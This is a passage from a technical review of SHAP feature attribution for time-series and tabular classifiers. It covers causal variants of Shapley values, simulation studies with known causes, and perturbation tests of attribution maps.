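A healthy person's expected reading after a breakfast of 100 is exactly 125, so diabetes isn't needed to explain a reading of 125. After a breakfast of 20, a healthy person would reach 125 only if the noise term were more than three standard deviations above zero.

We can compute SHAP values with the conditional rule for an ideal classifier that outputs these probabilities. The base value is 15%. Knowing only the intake leaves the probability at 15%, and knowing only the reading of 125 lowers it to 7.3%. For the patient who ate 20, intake therefore adds nothing if it is added first and 88.2 percentage points if it is added after glucose, which averages to +44.1. For the patient who ate 100, the two changes are 0 and −7.3, which average to −3.7.

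In a beeswarm plot, the small breakfast is a blue dot far to the right and the large one is a red dot left of zero. Martin and Haufe's beeswarm of 10,000 simulated patients has the same pattern. Someone who read it causally would conclude that a carbohydrate-rich breakfast protects against diabetes.

The classifier is right to use carbohydrate. A doctor who sees a reading of 125 should ask about breakfast, because the answer can raise the probability from 7% to 96% or lower it to almost zero. Martin and Haufe call carbohydrate a suppressor, an input that improves prediction by accounting for variation in another input.

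Collider bias can also give a real cause SHAP values with the wrong sign. In Martin and Haufe's second simulation, a high body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, and both BMI and diabetes raise two measures of blood sugar. High BMI still tends to receive negative SHAP values, because it partly explains a given blood sugar reading.

### What time order can settle

A later event can't cause an earlier one, so time order rules out some explanations. But an earlier event doesn't necessarily cause a later one, and the two may still share a common cause. The breakfast came before both the blood test and the diagnosis, but it didn't cause diabetes.

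The times in a record may also differ from when the events happened. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) points out that a diabetes code has the date of the diagnosis, and the disease may have begun much earlier. A reading from the month before the code can therefore be a consequence of the disease, even though it comes first in the data.

Neighbouring time steps usually carry nearly the same information. If heart rates at 10:00 and 10:01 are almost equal, a classifier has few examples from which to learn their separate effects, so it may rely on either reading or on their average. A peak at 10:01 in a heat map is therefore poor evidence that anything decisive happened in that minute.

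Medical records add a further problem, because people choose when to measure. Agniel and colleagues studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and compared how well a laboratory test's result predicted three-year survival with how well its timing did. Timing included the hour, the weekday and the time since the previous test of the same kind. For 174 kinds of test, at least one of the two improved on a prediction from age, sex and race, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them.

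A feature can help predict an outcome without causing it. In data on white blood cell tests, patients with a normal count at 4 a.m. had a lower survival rate (85.4%) than patients with an abnormally low (93.0%) or abnormally high (91.4%) count at 4 p.m. Doctors rarely order a blood test at 4 a.m. for someone who seems well, so a test ordered for that hour is a sign that the doctor was worried. Agniel and colleagues stress that the hour of the test does not affect the patient's health.

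They did not compute SHAP values, but a time-series classifier trained on such records can learn the same pattern. Analysts often fill the gaps between tests by repeating the last result, so any change in the signal means a new test was done. Some also add a signal for the hours since the last test. A large SHAP value for that signal could correctly describe how the classifier makes its prediction, but cancelling night-time tests would not save lives.

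The amount of data also depends on how ill the patient is. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Those in a category for severe illness had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in the healthiest category. An analyst who discards short recordings will therefore tend to keep sicker patients.

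Uneven sampling can create an apparent biological rhythm. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, researchers first attributed a daily glucose cycle in critically ill patients to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of it to more frequent sampling of sicker patients.

### Changing the order in which inputs arrive

Several researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into SHAP. Their methods change the weights in Shapley's formula, its value function or its players.

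Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, change the weights. For an order of arrival π, their formula is

φ(i) = Σ w(π) × [v(inputs up to and including i) − v(inputs before i)]

Ordinary SHAP gives the same weight, 1/d!, to every order in which the d features can be added. Frye and colleagues give weight only to orders in which known causes are added before their effects, and they use the conditional value function. The analyst can supply whatever causal knowledge is available, even a single cause-and-effect pair. The values still add up to the output minus the base value but no longer satisfy symmetry.

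If every time step must arrive after the previous one, only one order remains, and the formula shrinks to

φ(t) = v(steps 1 to t) − v(steps 1 to t − 1)

Frye and colleagues computed ordinary and time-ordered SHAP values for a neural network that detects epileptic seizures in one-second brain recordings of 178 readings each. The ordinary values, averaged over many recordings, varied by less than a factor of ten from start to end. The time-ordered values fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 readings.

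The early peak means that the first 25 readings, which cover about a seventh of a second, already contain most of the information the network can use. To check this interpretation, Frye and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the first t readings for each t. The classifiers' accuracy closely followed the running total of the time-ordered values. The peak does not show that the first seventh of a second triggers the seizure. The recordings begin at arbitrary moments and most seizures last 30 to 120 seconds, so no part of the one-second recording has a special role in the seizure.

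Time order is a risky substitute for causal order. In the example above, the model outputs the later of two readings, both readings equal 2, and their correlation is 0.9. The time-ordered SHAP values are 1.8 for the earlier reading and 0.2 for the later one. These values would be the same even if a hidden common cause produced the whole correlation, and then changing the earlier quantity would not affect the later one.

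Heskes and colleagues found another weakness in Frye and colleagues' method. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if exactly one of two unrelated readings is high, and 0 otherwise. When the output is 1, ordinary SHAP gives each reading +1/4. If the analyst declares that the first reading precedes the second, Frye and colleagues' method gives the first 0 and the second +1/2, although neither reading affects the other and the classifier treats them alike. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal assumptions cancel the benefits of their method and advise having an expert check the assumptions first.

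### Changing the value function

Heskes and colleagues keep all the orders and change the value function to

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(inputs in S = their values in this case) ]

Intervening in the world changes the measured quantities themselves, so any inputs downstream of them in the causal graph can change too. Janzing and colleagues interpret the marginal rule as an intervention that changes only the numbers fed to the model.

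The two-reading model shows the difference. Each pair gives the value of the earlier reading and then the later one:

| Method | Earlier reading affects later one | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.9 and 1.1 |
| Asymmetric, in time order | 1.8 and 0.2 | 1.8 and 0.2 |
| Causal Shapley | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0 and 2 |

Only causal Shapley values change with the causal structure. The method can also split each value into a direct effect on the output and an indirect effect through other inputs. The earlier reading's value of 0.9 is entirely indirect.

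Heskes and colleagues' method requires a causal ordering of the inputs, which may be partial. Where the ordering leaves a correlation unexplained, the analyst has to judge whether it comes from a common cause or from mutual influence. For example, obesity and sleep apnoea could be related in either way, and the analyst may not be able to tell which from the data alone.

Causal Shapley values still explain the classifier's output. In the infection example, lowering the patient's temperature also lowers the predicted risk, so temperature still receives attribution. Martin and Haufe computed causal Shapley values for the breakfast example, and the values for high carbohydrate intake were still negative.

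Do-Shapley values, which Jung and others proposed in 2022, replace the classifier's output with the outcome itself:

v(S) = E[ Y | do(inputs in S = their values in this case) ]

Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, illustrate this with a model of salaries. Granting someone a degree may change their seniority, but it can't change their age. The do-Shapley rule therefore leaves the likely ages unchanged, while the conditional rule shifts them because people with degrees differ in age from people without them.

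Earlier implementations needed a separate formula, with its own fitted models, for each coalition. Parafita and colleagues instead train one structural causal model, a set of equations that generates each variable from its causes, and use it to simulate every intervention. They also skip calculating a coalition's value when it must equal the value of a smaller coalition. In a test with 100 variables and 1,000 sampled orders, skipping this step reduced the calculation time from about 26 minutes to about 21.

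The method requires the full causal graph. It allows hidden common causes only if the observed data still determine the value of every coalition the calculation uses. Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the graph can distort the results. They also assume that every combination of input values has some chance of occurring. This assumption is hard to meet in recordings, because a heart rate of 60 one second and 150 the next almost never happens, so the equations have to extrapolate to such cases.

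An input that does not cause the outcome, directly or through other variables, always has a do-Shapley value of zero. This is correct for effects in the world, but it can make every input's value zero. For example, if a classifier recognises gestures from accelerometer readings, every reading has a value of zero because the gesture causes the readings. Do-Shapley values also describe population averages. They add up to the average outcome under the interventions minus the overall average, and one patient's outcome can differ from the average under those interventions.

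Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley values to keep useful consequences of the outcome while removing collider bias. For input i and coalition S, they replace the usual change in v with

E[ Y | input i, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ]

The input under study keeps its observed value, and an intervention sets the inputs in S. If someone forces glucose to 125, the reading contains no information about diabetes, so knowing how much carbohydrate was in breakfast doesn't change what the reading implies about the disease. Carbohydrate therefore gets a value of zero. Glucose keeps its attribution because an observed reading contains information about diabetes. In the second simulation, BMI regains its positive association with the disease.

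Another test of cc-Shapley used measurements of eight proteins and a published causal graph to predict the level of one of the proteins. High levels of the protein PKC had mixed or negative Shapley values, although PKC by itself had a slight positive association with the target. The cc-Shapley values kept the positive association. This agrees with the theory, but the test didn't compare either set of values with PKC's true effect.

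The method needs a known causal graph without hidden common causes and two fitted models for each input and coalition. Its values may not add up to the output minus the base value, so a waterfall plot can't show them. A positive value is also not a treatment effect. In this example, glucose gets a positive value in some patients even though lowering it would not remove the diabetes.

### Changing the players

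Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, treat the arrows of the causal graph as the players in the Shapley game. Their method, DAG-SHAP, can send the value an input has in the case being explained along one arrow while the input's other arrows carry different values. The arrows into an input must be added before the arrows out of it. An input's total attribution is the sum of the attributions of its outgoing arrows.

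Sun and colleagues illustrate the method with two inputs. X₁ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and X₂ equals X₁ plus an independent amount with the same distribution. In a recording, X₂ could be a reading that builds on the previous one. The output is the larger of the two inputs. When X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, half of X₂'s value comes from X₁, and they argue that X₁ should receive credit for that half.

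They report values of 3/4 for X₁ and 5/4 for X₂ when whole inputs are the players, and 3/2 and 1/2 when arrows are. These figures assume a base value of 0, but the method fills in unset values at random, so the base value should be the average output, which is 1. With that correction, X₁ and X₂ get 1/4 and 3/4 when whole inputs are the players, and 1/2 each when arrows are. Using arrows still shifts credit towards the earlier input, X₁, but X₁ now ties with X₂ instead of outranking it.

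DAG-SHAP needs a complete, loop-free causal graph of the inputs and a way to simulate each input from its causes. Like causal Shapley values, it explains the model's output. Sun and colleagues state that their goal is attribution for one case, not estimation of causal effects.

### The breakfast patients under each method

The table applies every definition to two patients with a glucose reading of 125, one with an intake of 20 and the other 100. It uses the ideal classifier, and values are rounded to the nearest percentage point. The output is 81 points above the base value for the first patient and 15 points below it for the second.

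| Method | Intake of 20: carbohydrate | Intake of 20: glucose | Intake of 100: carbohydrate | Intake of 100: glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | +49 | +32 | −15 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | +44 | +36 | −4 | −11 |
| Asymmetric | 0 | +81 | 0 | −15 |
| Causal Shapley | +37 | +44 | −11 | −4 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | +36 | 0 | −11 |
| DAG-SHAP | +22 | +59 | +1 | −16 |

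Neither input causes diabetes, so only the do-Shapley row correctly describes effects in the world, but it doesn't help with the diagnosis. Asymmetric and cc-Shapley values both remove the misleading credit for breakfast. Martin and Haufe prefer their own method because asymmetric values can miss useful consequences of the outcome. If an infection raises a blood marker and the marker raises temperature, the marker must be added before temperature. Temperature then adds no information and gets a value of zero, even though it would be a useful sign on its own.

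Even a correct do-Shapley value may not answer the doctor's question, because it splits joint effects among features, as ordinary SHAP values do. If two treatments work only together, each gets half the credit, but stopping either one would remove the whole benefit.

An analyst who knows the causal graph well enough to compute do-Shapley values can usually use the same equations to estimate the effect of a specific action. The analyst should name the action, because a drug, pain relief and bed rest may all slow the heart by ten beats a minute but affect the patient differently.

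## Simulations in which the true causes are known

The true causes of an outcome are rarely known for real recordings. In a simulation, researchers write the rule that produces the outcome, so they can compare a SHAP plot directly with that rule. *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI* (Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough comparison for sequences, using 100,000 simulated children followed from birth to age 16.

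### Twelve rules for simulated childhoods

Each simulated child has three fixed characteristics: the mother's age at the birth, the parents' origin and whether a parent has diabetes. Three signals count adverse events in each year of life: Loss, SES (socioeconomic status) and Dynamic (family dynamics). The researchers based the event rates on DANLIFE, a Danish cohort. A year's count depends on the previous year's count and on the fixed characteristics. Dynamic events are also more common in years with Loss or SES events.

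Twelve rules then determine which children develop a disease (a positive outcome). To imitate errors in real records, Coupland and colleagues switched 10% of the positive outcomes in the training data to negative and an equal number of negative outcomes to positive. They left the outcomes of the 20,000 test children unchanged, so a classifier that had learned the rules could classify every test child correctly.

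Six classifiers were trained on each rule: logistic regression, XGBoost and four neural networks (MLSTM-FCN, InceptionTime, ResNet and LSTMAttention). The table gives each rule and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) in percent, averaged over three training runs. The AUPRC is 100% when a classifier ranks every positive child above every negative one. Random ranking gives an AUPRC about equal to the share of positive children, which is 1.8% for Order 3.

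| Rule | A child is positive if there are | Positive children (%) | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Neural networks, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | One or more Loss events in the first two years | 2.96 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.94–100.00 |
| Period 2 | Two or more Loss events in the first five years | 2.27 | 99.96 | 100.00 | 99.84–100.00 |
| Period 3 | Loss events whose weighted sum exceeds 1 | 1.68 | 89.26 | 99.22 | 95.47–99.89 |
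| Repeats 1 | Four or more consecutive Dynamic events | 1.37 | 51.52 | 99.98 | 99.84–100.00 |
| Repeats 2 | Two or more runs of two years with Dynamic events | 1.30 | 30.78 | 99.68 | 97.06–98.67 |
| Repeats 3 | Two consecutive years with both Loss and SES events | 1.77 | 36.87 | 95.81 | 98.68–100.00 |
| Order 1 | Dynamic and Loss events, with the first Dynamic event earlier | 5.68 | 44.93 | 98.20 | 99.39–99.99 |
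| Order 2 | Two Dynamic events before the first Loss event | 1.98 | 24.72 | 90.63 | 97.50–99.96 |
| Order 3 | Events as in Order 1, and no SES events | 1.80 | 17.12 | 94.34 | 98.89–99.98 |
| Timing 1 | Loss and SES events in the same year | 3.10 | 26.59 | 99.99 | 99.95–100.00 |
| Timing 2 | Loss and SES events within a year of each other, twice | 1.11 | 21.15 | 98.71 | 75.01–99.70 |
| Timing 3 | Loss and SES events within four years of each other, twice | 2.50 | 44.87 | 98.15 | 59.82–99.80 |

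Logistic regression gives each cell a fixed weight, so it can't represent a rule in which a Dynamic event matters only if a Loss event follows. A more familiar accuracy measure, the area under the ROC curve, would have hidden this failure. On Order 3, logistic regression had a 94% chance of ranking a random positive child above a random negative one, but most of the children it flagged were still negative because so few children were positive.

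The neural networks learned nearly all the rules, though LSTMAttention did poorly on Timing 2 and Timing 3. High accuracy matters because an explanation of a classifier that hasn't learned a rule can't be expected to reveal that rule.

### What the beeswarm plots revealed

Coupland and colleagues computed SHAP values for individual cells, then combined them across ages in one beeswarm plot, which has a row for each signal, and across signals in another, which has a row for each age. The axes are labelled "Mean SHAP Value", so the researchers seem to have averaged the cells instead of summing them. Averaging leaves the pattern of dots unchanged but shrinks a contribution of +3 in a single year to +0.19 over 16 years.

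The plots worked well for the Period 3 rule, which gives a Loss event a weight of 1 in the first two years of life, 0.5 at ages 2 to 4, 0.2 at ages 5 to 11 and 0.1 after that. The plot by signal showed that only Loss was influential, and the plot by age showed larger contributions at younger ages. Since only one signal mattered, a reader could safely conclude that early losses raise the risk most. However, the plots would not reveal the threshold. A single Loss event in the first year scores exactly 1, which is not enough for a positive outcome.

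For Order 1, the plot by signal again identified the right signals. Most of the models ranked Dynamic and Loss highest, and children without these events tended to have negative contributions. The plot by age had no clear trend. (The study's text labels this figure Order 3, but the caption and the text's own description of the rule both match Order 1.)

These plots could not have shown the order of events even if the SHAP values had been exact. Suppose half the children have a Dynamic event at age 3 and a Loss event at age 9, and the other half have the same events in the opposite order. The reference child has no events. If a classifier perfectly follows the rule "Dynamic before Loss", both events have SHAP values of +0.5 for the first half of the children and zero for the second. If the rule is "Loss before Dynamic", these values are swapped. The two opposite rules therefore produce identical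 plots, in which the rows for Dynamic, Loss, age 3 and age 9 each have half their dots at +0.5 and half at zero.

### Maps of individual children

The order was visible in heat maps with one cell for each signal and year. Coupland and colleagues showed one positive and one negative child for Order 1. The positive child's Dynamic and Loss events both had large positive SHAP values. The negative child's Loss event also had a positive value, but the negative values for the earlier years without Dynamic events outweighed it.

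Timing 1 gave similar results. In the negative child, a Loss event raised the output, and the absence of an SES event in the same year lowered it by at least as much. In the positive child, the two events occurred together and had large positive values. In several networks, events unrelated to the rule also had small values.

These maps are easier to interpret for someone who already knows the rule. A positive child with a Dynamic event at age 3 and a Loss event at age 9 fits "Dynamic before Loss", but also fits "both events, in any order" and "both events within six years". A reader would need to compare many children whose events differ in order and spacing to choose between these rules. The study did not test whether anyone could work out an unknown rule this way.

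The maps for Order 3 were much less clear. XGBoost and ResNet gave an SES event a negative value, as the rule suggests, but several other models gave it a value near zero. For the one child shown with a positive outcome, InceptionTime gave every Dynamic event a negative value, even though a positive outcome requires a Dynamic event and InceptionTime's AUPRC on this rule was 99.98%.

### Why an accurate classifier can have a misleading map

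A map can disagree with the rule because of the classifier, the values that replace absent inputs, the software's approximation or the way Shapley's formula divides credit. The negative Dynamic values can't come from the formula alone. Under Order 3, adding a Dynamic event to a child's history can turn a negative outcome into a positive one but never the reverse. If a classifier matched the rule on every input, the exact marginal SHAP value of a Dynamic event would therefore be zero or positive, whatever the background data.

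The SHAP formula can give later Dynamic events positive values even though the rule refers only to the first. Suppose a child has Dynamic events at ages 2 and 4 and a Loss event at age 6. If the first Dynamic event is absent, the second satisfies the rule instead. Compared with a child who has no events, the exact SHAP values for a perfect classifier are +2/3 for the Loss event and +1/6 for each Dynamic event. Coupland and colleagues consider it wrong for XGBoost to give later Dynamic events positive values, but in this example a positive value is correct. This doesn't explain why XGBoost also gave some Dynamic events negative values.

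The near-zero values for SES could also be right for some children. If a child has only the SES event, removing it changes nothing, so its value should be zero. But if a child also has Dynamic and Loss events in the right order, the exact values are +1/6 for Dynamic, +1/6 for Loss and −1/3 for SES, so SES should have the largest contribution in absolute value.

For the neural networks, Coupland and colleagues used Gradient SHAP, which does not switch inputs on and off. According to SHAP's documentation, the method averages slopes and only approximates SHAP values. For a case x and a background example r, input i receives

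average over r and α of (xᵢ − rᵢ) × [slope of f with respect to input i at r + α(x − r)]

where α is a random number between 0 and 1. The classifier therefore has to process blends of two children, including some with 0.4 of a Dynamic event. No real child has a fraction of an event, so the training data do not determine how the network should respond.

This can reverse a sign even when the classifier is right about every possible child. Let d be 1 if a child has an early Dynamic event and l be 1 if the child has a later Loss event. Consider the score

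7·d·l − 6·d²·l

When d and l are 0 or 1, the score is 1 if both events occur and 0 otherwise, as Order 1 requires. For a child with both events, compared with a child with neither, each event's exact SHAP value is +0.5. Along the straight line between the two children, d and l both equal α. The slope for d is 7α − 12α², which averages −0.5, and the slope for l is 7α − 6α², which averages +1.5. Gradient SHAP would therefore give the Dynamic event a negative value, although the event never lowers a real child's score.

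There is no evidence that InceptionTime behaved in exactly this way. It may instead have not followed the rule for unusual combinations of events, which are too rare in the test data to affect its accuracy much. A SHAP estimator that switches whole cells on and off would help distinguish between these explanations. If the Dynamic values became positive, the approximation would be the likely cause.

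Captum's *GradientShap*, another implementation of the method, assumes that inputs are independent and uses an all-zero reference if the analyst does not supply one. Coupland and colleagues do not name the implementation they used for the networks or describe the background data. With an all-zero reference and no added noise, xᵢ − rᵢ is zero for any year without events, so that year's SHAP value must also be zero. Their maps have nonzero values for such years, which suggests that the background included children with events or that the software added noise.

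Differences between models in the size of their SHAP values are also hard to interpret. XGBoost had the widest spread of values and InceptionTime one of the narrowest. But SHAP explains XGBoost's output in log-odds by default, and the study doesn't give the output scale for the networks. Some of the maps' colour scales run to 4, and an exact contribution to a probability can't be that large. InceptionTime's contributions may have looked small only because its output was on a different scale.

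Comparing the four networks with each other is safer than comparing them with XGBoost, because the networks share an estimator. A comparison with XGBoost changes both the classifier and the estimator, which makes the source of any disagreement harder to identify. The networks' attributions for the same children differed despite similar accuracy on Order 3, so the shared rule and Shapley's formula can't explain all the differences.

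A cleaner test in the simulation would be to compute SHAP values for the rule, using the same background data. This is possible because the rule is a function that takes a child's history and outputs 0 or 1. A classifier that reproduced the rule exactly would have these same SHAP values. Differences between them and a classifier's exact SHAP values would therefore come from the classifier, while differences between its exact and approximate values would come from the estimator.

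Coupland and colleagues conclude that SHAP explanations often don't match the causal relationships. Their results show that this can happen even when all the causes are among the inputs and the classifier is almost perfect. They judged the maps by eye and described only a few children, so the study can't show how often it happens.

### Scoring maps numerically

Other simulations replace visual judgement with a score. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents software that adds a distinctive pattern to part of an artificial series and records its location, so the analyst can measure, for example, what share of the attribution falls inside the correct window. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) uses the same construction and varies the length and strength of the pattern between classes to test whether these differences affect the evaluation.

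A classifier may use only part of a pattern. If the pattern lasts 20 steps and the classifier uses only the first five, an accurate map highlights only those five. The map then gets a perfect score for the share of attribution that falls inside the pattern, but only 25% for the share of the pattern it highlights, even though it describes the classifier correctly.

Kim and Park tested their GroupSegment-SHAP method on artificial recordings with 12 signals and 100 time steps. One or two blocks, each combining a group of signals with a stretch of time, determined the target. In a harder version, they added blocks that were correlated with the true ones but had no effect on the target, to check whether a method wrongly gives them credit. However, the true causes have the same block shape as the units their method scores, so the test favours it over methods that work cell by cell.

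### Customers who report bugs and renew

In the childhood simulation, the classifiers received every variable in the rule. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, describes a harder problem in which two important variables are hidden from the model. An XGBoost model predicts from eight inputs whether each of 10,000 simulated customers will renew a subscription, but it does not receive the customer's need for the product or the number of bugs the customer encountered. The data are not a time series, since each customer has only one row.

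The simulation code includes the true formula for renewal. To measure an input's true effect, Dillon and colleagues set that input to the same value for every customer, let the simulation recalculate everything that depends on it, and recorded the average renewal rate. They repeated this for a range of values and drew the resulting curve on top of the SHAP scatter plot.

| Input | True effect on renewal | Pattern in the SHAP values |
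|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | None | More reports, higher prediction |
| Discount | Small increase | Larger discount, lower prediction |
| Advertising spend | None | More spending, higher prediction |
| Economy | Increase | Close to the true effect |
| Sales calls | Increase | Increase, but too small |

Discounts, advertising and bug reports had the three longest bars in the global bar plot. A manager who acted on these attributions would spend money on useless advertising, cut a discount that helps slightly and perhaps allow more bugs.

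In the code, the discount's apparent effect is far from its real one because the sales team gives larger discounts to customers with less need for the product. Customers whose need is one unit below zero get an average discount of about 31%, compared with 19% for those one unit above. The extra discount raises the first group's log-odds of renewal by only about 0.04, while their lower need reduces them by about 2.5. Need isn't one of the model's inputs, so the model predicts that customers with large discounts are more likely to leave.

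People who need the product use it more, so they encounter more bugs and are more likely to report them. They are also more likely to renew. Encountering a bug slightly lowers the chance of renewal, and reporting it has no effect.

XGBoost captured the economy's effect on renewal correctly because the simulation generated the economy variable independently of the other inputs and the hidden variables. The variable's relationship with renewal therefore came only from its own effect. Such independence is rare in observational data, though experiments can create it by assigning an input at random.

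Including a consequence of an action among a model's inputs can hide the action's effect, as happened with sales calls. According to the coefficients in the simulation code, each call raises the log-odds of renewal by about 0.27, but only 0.035 of this is direct. The rest comes mainly from calls increasing customers' need and their interactions with the company. When the XGBoost model's inputs included these interactions, they received most of the credit they shared with sales calls. When Dillon and colleagues retrained the model on sales calls alone, the SHAP values came much closer to the true effect.

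### When double machine learning helps

Advertising depends on monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade, both of which are in the data. Dillon and colleagues could therefore adjust for them with double machine learning, a method for estimating causal effects. It has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict advertising spend from the other inputs, and subtract the prediction from the actual spend.
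2. Train a model to predict renewal from the same inputs, and subtract that prediction from the actual outcome.
3. Test whether the leftover variation in spending predicts the leftover variation in renewal.

If A is the leftover spending and R the leftover renewal for each customer, a simple estimate of the effect is the slope

Σ(A × R) / Σ(A²)

The method found no evidence that advertising affects renewal (P = 0.85). This agrees with the true effect of zero, though a high P-value alone would not prove that the effect is zero. Once usage and time since the upgrade are known, the only remaining variation in advertising spending comes from a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99 applied to usage. An estimate based on so little variation could easily miss a modest effect.

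The same method failed for discounts because it could not adjust for the customer's hidden need. It estimated a large negative effect, but the true effect is slightly positive. An analyst without access to the simulation code could not have detected the error from the output.

The brackets on SHAP's bar plot join redundant inputs, which can help find measured variables to adjust for. In this example, they linked advertising to usage and upgrades but showed discounts as fairly independent of the other inputs, because the variable that distorted the effect of discounts was not in the data. Dillon and colleagues recommend a randomised experiment in such cases, or a partial substitute such as emailing a random selection of customers to encourage them to try a feature.

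### Faults in a simulated chemical plant

*Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences from the Tennessee Eastman Process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 controls. The simulation can introduce 20 faults, and researchers know where most of them begin. A recurrent neural network identifies the fault from the sequences.

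Gravanis and colleagues compared SHAP with Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes between the case and a single reference. Gradient SHAP does much the same with many references. They averaged each variable's contributions over the input sequences from the first 100 samples after a fault began, then normalised them. The table gives the scores for two faults, both of which the network recognised with 99% accuracy. Fault 11 is a random variation in the temperature of the water entering the reactor's cooling system, and Fault 8 is a random variation in the composition of one of the feeds.

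| Variable | Fault 11: SHAP | Fault 11: Integrated Gradients | Fault 8: SHAP | Fault 8: Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 5.74 | 4.34 | 0.93 | −0.39 |
| Reactor cooling-water flow (control) | 4.00 | 5.01 | 0.85 | 1.62 |
| Reactor cooling-water outlet temperature | 0.65 | 2.11 | 1.60 | 6.37 |
| Compressor work | −0.08 | −0.15 | 5.04 | −0.18 |
| Separator cooling-water outlet temperature | 0.35 | 0.23 | 2.28 | −0.24 |
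| Stripper temperature | −0.10 | 0.01 | −3.19 | 0.27 |

The SHAP scores for fault 11 sum to about zero across all 53 variables, so the normalisation evidently subtracted their average. Many variables with almost no contribution therefore have scores around −0.3, and a slightly negative score does not mean that a variable counted as evidence against the fault.

For fault 11, both methods pointed to the right part of the plant, which would help an engineer decide where to look. But the fault begins with the temperature of the incoming water, which is not among the variables, and the highest scores belong to variables it affects. Warmer water cools the reactor less, and the control system responds by changing the flow. An engineer who took the high score for cooling-water flow to mean that its valve was broken might replace a working valve.

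Fault 8 is harder to judge. Gravanis and colleagues argue that SHAP was more informative than Integrated Gradients because its top two variables deviated further from normal. They expect larger deviations close to a fault because the control system absorbs the disturbance farther from it. But a variable can also deviate because the control system is using it to compensate. The plant's measurements of the three varying components in the mixture entering the reactor are closer to the origin of the fault, and neither method gave them a high score.

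Their ranking also omits the stripper temperature, whose SHAP score of −3.19 is the second largest in absolute value. This variable lowered the network's score for the correct fault, and an account of the decision should include it.

Gravanis and colleagues judged the explanations by their own knowledge of the process rather than scoring them against the known origins of the faults. They also don't specify which SHAP estimator or background data they used. An engineer could use the simulator to test any causal reading directly. If they reran fault 11 with the cooling-water flow held constant, the temperature of the incoming water would still vary. Holding that temperature constant instead would remove the fault.

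## Perturbation and repeat-run tests on real time series

Nobody can rerun a real patient's night in hospital with one variable held constant, as an engineer can with a simulated fault. With real recordings, researchers therefore check attributions against the classifier instead. In a perturbation test, they corrupt the readings with the highest attributions and measure how much the classifier's output changes. In a repeat-run test, they estimate the same SHAP values several times and measure how much the estimates vary.

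### Corrupting the highest-ranked readings

If an attribution method has found the readings a classifier relies on, replacing those readings should change the output more than replacing others. Papadeas and colleagues used two scores based on this idea. The first, InterpretTime, has three steps:

1. Rank the readings with positive attributions and ignore the rest.
2. For each of a range of thresholds, make one copy of the series in which random values replace the readings ranked above the threshold, and another in which they replace those ranked below it.
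3. Run the classifier on each copy and calculate the relative fall in the probability of the class it first predicted, (S(X) − S(X̄)) / S(X), where X is the original series and X̄ the copy.

A fall in probability from 0.80 to 0.20 counts as 0.75, because the fall is divided by the starting probability. The AUCSE summary is high if the probability falls a lot as the top-ranked readings disappear. The F-score summary also accounts for whether the low-ranked readings have little effect.

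The second score, AUC Difference, takes its replacement values from the average series of the class least compatible with the classifier's prediction. The deletion half replaces the case's readings with values from that average series, starting with the highest-ranked reading. The insertion half starts from the average series and puts the real readings back in the same order. The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. If the probability averages 0.7 during insertion and 0.3 during deletion, the score is 0.4.

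AUC Difference ranks readings by the absolute value of their attributions, which can penalise a correct explanation. The two-signal classifier predicts an 82% chance that its patient will not get worse. For that class the signs flip, so a3 contributes +0.7 and a1, a2 and b2 contribute −0.4 each. Replacing a3 with zero lowers the probability to 69%, but replacing a1 next raises it to 88%, above the original 82%. InterpretTime avoids this by corrupting only a3, but leaves the three negative values untested.

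Both scores are usually averaged over a dataset, and a good average can include many cases in which corrupting the readings made no difference to the model's output. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) recommends plotting the distribution of the drops in output across cases.

### Eight ways to cut a series into segments

Papadeas and colleagues compared eight ways of cutting a series into the blocks that serve as players. The simplest cuts the series into equal lengths. The other seven (ClaSP, information gain, greedy Gaussian, NNSegment, binary, bottom-up and KernelCPD) look for points where the data change.

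They explained four classifiers: a residual neural network (ResNet), a random forest, MiniRocket (a relative of ROCKET) and QUANT, which feeds quantiles of many intervals to an ensemble of trees. The five datasets differed widely in length:

| Dataset | Signals | Time steps | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GunPoint (drawing a gun or pointing) | 1 | 150 | 2 |
| UWAVE (hand gestures) | 3 | 315 | 8 |
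| EOG (eye movements) | 2 | 1,250 | 12 |
| KeplerLightCurves (brightness of stars) | 1 | 4,767 | 7 |
| MilitaryPress (a weightlifting exercise) | 8 | 161 | 4 |

For each combination, they computed SHAP values with a background of zeros and with the average training series. They also varied the replacement values in InterpretTime.

For most pairings of classifier and dataset, neither the segmentation method nor the background made much difference. Equal-length segments usually did as well as the alternatives or better, partly because the other methods often produced nearly equal segments. Equal-length segments also take almost no computation, so an analyst without a specific reason to choose another method can use them.

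Papadeas and colleagues also conclude that the number of segments matters more than the method. This conclusion has less support, because they report results for different methods, backgrounds and replacement values, but not for a range of segment counts.

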